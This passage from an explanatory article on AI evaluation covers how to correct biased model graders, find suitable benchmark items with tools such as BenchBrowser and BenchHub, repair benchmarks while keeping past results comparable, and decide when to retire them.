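The 25-point gap describes one model's replies and may be different for another model. Suppose a newer model passes exact match 80% of the time. If the company subtracts the old gap, it gets 55% and concludes that the new model is the better tutor by 9 points. But the new model may give answers away more often. If teachers accept only 42% of its replies, its gap is 38 points and it is probably the worse tutor.

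Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, seems easier to reuse. It relies on the old criterion's *sensitivity*, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. In the table above these are 40/45, or 89%, and 25/55, or 45%. The estimate is

(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.71 + 0.455 − 1) / (0.889 + 0.455 − 1), or about 48%.

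*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind for model graders. It argues that the estimate stays unbiased even if the new outputs differ from the ones people labelled, as long as the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right and not on other features such as which model wrote it. The paper calls this assumption "mild and realistic".

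Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. He used answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. He measured the graders by *Youden's J*, the denominator of the formula above, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. On biology, one grader had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

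When Fiedler used one correction for both models in biology, a comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The corrections worked fairly well in mathematics, where J differed less between the models. In one of Fiedler's simulations, sharing a correction between two models with very different values of J was worse than making no correction. A low J also magnifies every error, because the formula divides by J. In the tutoring example J is 0.34, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes an error of about 3 points in the estimate.

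Fiedler accepts that evaluators can share a correction between models once separate checks have shown that the grader treats them alike, although close comparisons remain risky. But those checks take much of the labour that sharing was meant to save. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula. The safest course is to double-grade a new sample for every model in the comparison, and to repeat this after major retraining or a change of grader.

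### Searching old benchmarks for suitable items

Step 2 is slow when a benchmark has thousands of items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built to help. The user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions that would test it. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for similar ones, and a model removes results that are clearly off topic.

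BenchBrowser is good at revealing thin coverage. When it searched for items that test writing functions in Python, a model grader judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with only 10% for the programming language Go. A company that works in Go should therefore be wary of a general coding score from these suites.

Ten language-technology practitioners tested the tool by making 4,260 judgements of whether retrieved items suited a stated use. Their average ratings were mostly close to the model grader's, but the two agreed only weakly to moderately on which items were more relevant (correlations from 0.15 to 0.50). For one group of uses, the practitioners' average relevance rating was 0.58, compared with the model's 0.88. The trial did not test whether people chose better benchmarks after using the tool.

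Relevant items can also give conflicting results. Diddee and colleagues found that models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on HellaSwag items about the same subject. They attribute such conflicts partly to differences in format and grading. The tool can reveal the conflict, but someone still has to determine which ranking, if either, suits the new use.

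*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes BenchHub, which lets users combine old items into a new test. It holds 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in 10 languages, each labeled by subject, required skill and cultural focus. About 65% of the English items fell outside their benchmarks' advertised subjects, so a team may find useful items in a benchmark with an unrelated name.

BenchHub compared 15 open models on a general mix of items and on a set chosen for an English legal chatbot, made up of legal items that required reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B came first on the general mix and Qwen3-30B came first on the legal set, so the choice of items can change which model a company picks. The company would still need lawyers to judge the two models' answers to learn which one gives better legal help.

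A language model assigns BenchHub's labels, and it got the subject right 87% of the time on a validation set. The BenchHub paper reports that its results hold up with labelling errors of up to 1.5%, but the error rate for subjects is about 13%. Recombined items also keep any faults they had, including leaked answers. Neither tool can supply items for a skill that no existing benchmark tests.

### Checklists and item-level results

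Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark makers, with four points about reused datasets. Makers should:

- state whether they adapted earlier work
- report its strengths and limitations
- compare models' results on the new and original versions
- explain what they changed and how this improves validity.

The checklist can expose borrowing that the makers haven't thought through. A difference between the old and new results shows that the changes mattered, but not which version better measures the capability of interest. The rest of the checklist includes justifying the benchmark's relevance to real applications, which many makers haven't done. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks in the review came with any evidence of validity, and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

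Bean and colleagues demonstrate the checklist on GSM8K, but GSM8K's makers wrote it from scratch, so the demonstration doesn't test the checklist's four points on reuse. Bean and colleagues also say that people can use the checklist to adapt old benchmarks to new domains. However, someone who only quotes an old score for a new purpose isn't making a benchmark, and may never think to fill in the checklist.

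Publishing every model's answer to every item would let outsiders check more of a benchmark themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* demonstrates this with OpenEval, which contains more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record includes the exact input, the model's settings, its response and the scores. Outsiders can use these records to look for items that weak models pass and strong models fail, which may have wrong answer keys.

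These data can't reveal a missing skill, but they could reduce the work of double grading. If the responses suit the new task, experts can grade them without anyone running the models again. Coverage is uneven, with as few as 11 models for some datasets. Publishing items can also make them more likely to leak into training data. According to the paper, this risk is manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked scores. An evaluator who keeps a test secret could still publish the marks for each numbered item without the questions.

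### Repairing a test without losing the old results

Repairing a benchmark makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. If a model scores 70% on the original benchmark and its successor scores 77% on the repaired version, the successor may be better or the repaired test may be easier.

When a repair only removes faulty items, anyone with a model's item-level results can recalculate its score without running it again, even if its developer has withdrawn it. Suppose a model passed 700 of 1,000 items, and the benchmark's makers later remove 100 items, of which it had passed 20. Its new score is 680 out of 900, or 75.6%. If only the grading criterion changes, the makers can regrade saved responses.

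If the questions change, the makers have to run both versions on the same models. *Deprecating Benchmarks* points out that a benchmark used only for testing is easy to replace in this respect, because people can run the new version straight away on models that took the old one. An invented set of results might look like this:

| Model | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% |
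| B | 50% | 58% |
| C | 60% | 67% |
| D | 70% | 77% |

The four models score 6 to 8 points higher on the repaired version than on the original, with an average gain of 7. A withdrawn model that scored 55% on the original would probably score about 62% on the repaired version. For a model that scored well above 70% on the original, the conversion would be a guess, since none of the four scored that high.

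The link can also fail for a model unlike the others. Suppose model E scores 80% on the original and 79% on the repaired version, but converting its original score gives 87%. E may have memorised answers to the original, as some models did with SWE-bench Verified. The converted score would then make E look better than it is, so the makers should use models from several developers to link the versions and publish each model's pair of scores.

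If the repaired version also tests a new skill, such as explaining, a score converted from one version to the other is only a prediction, and it could be wrong for a model trained heavily on word problems. The benchmark's makers could publish both scores for a while, using the original to continue the historical record and the repaired version for claims about what models can do now.

### When to stop

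Benchmarks often stay in use after people learn of their faults. By 2023, for example, RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use beyond 2024, according to the paper on item-level data. *Deprecating Benchmarks* argues that AI companies have little reason to retire tests on which their models look good, and that benchmark makers may want to protect their earlier work.

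It proposes seven grounds for retirement: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, frequent labelling errors, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in the meaning of a task or its labels. For example, it cites a finding that 57% of the virology questions examined in MMLU contained errors. A benchmark's makers might fix leaked or mislabelled items and keep the rest, but they usually have to retire a test built on a mistaken assumption.

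Whoever retires a benchmark should then publish a report explaining what is wrong, which parts remain valid and how to interpret past results, and post a notice wherever the benchmark first appeared. Government bodies or industry panels could do this for benchmarks whose makers no longer maintain them, with a right of appeal. The proposal includes two worked examples based on SWE-bench, but they are partly fictional, so they don't show that the process works.

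The paper sets no thresholds, so users have to choose their own. The tutoring company might decide to stop reporting the exact-match pass rate as a success rate if the gap is more than 10 points. In the double-graded sample of 100, the interval of 14 to 36 points lies entirely above that limit, so the company should stop.

If the company had graded only 20 replies and found the same pattern, the interval would run from 1.5 to 48.5 points, and the company could say nobody had proved the gap was too large. Requiring proof of drift therefore rewards small checks. When mistakes are serious, a better rule is to use the score only if the whole interval is below the limit.

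Stopping one use doesn't have to mean retiring the benchmark, since GSM8K can still rule out models that are bad at arithmetic.
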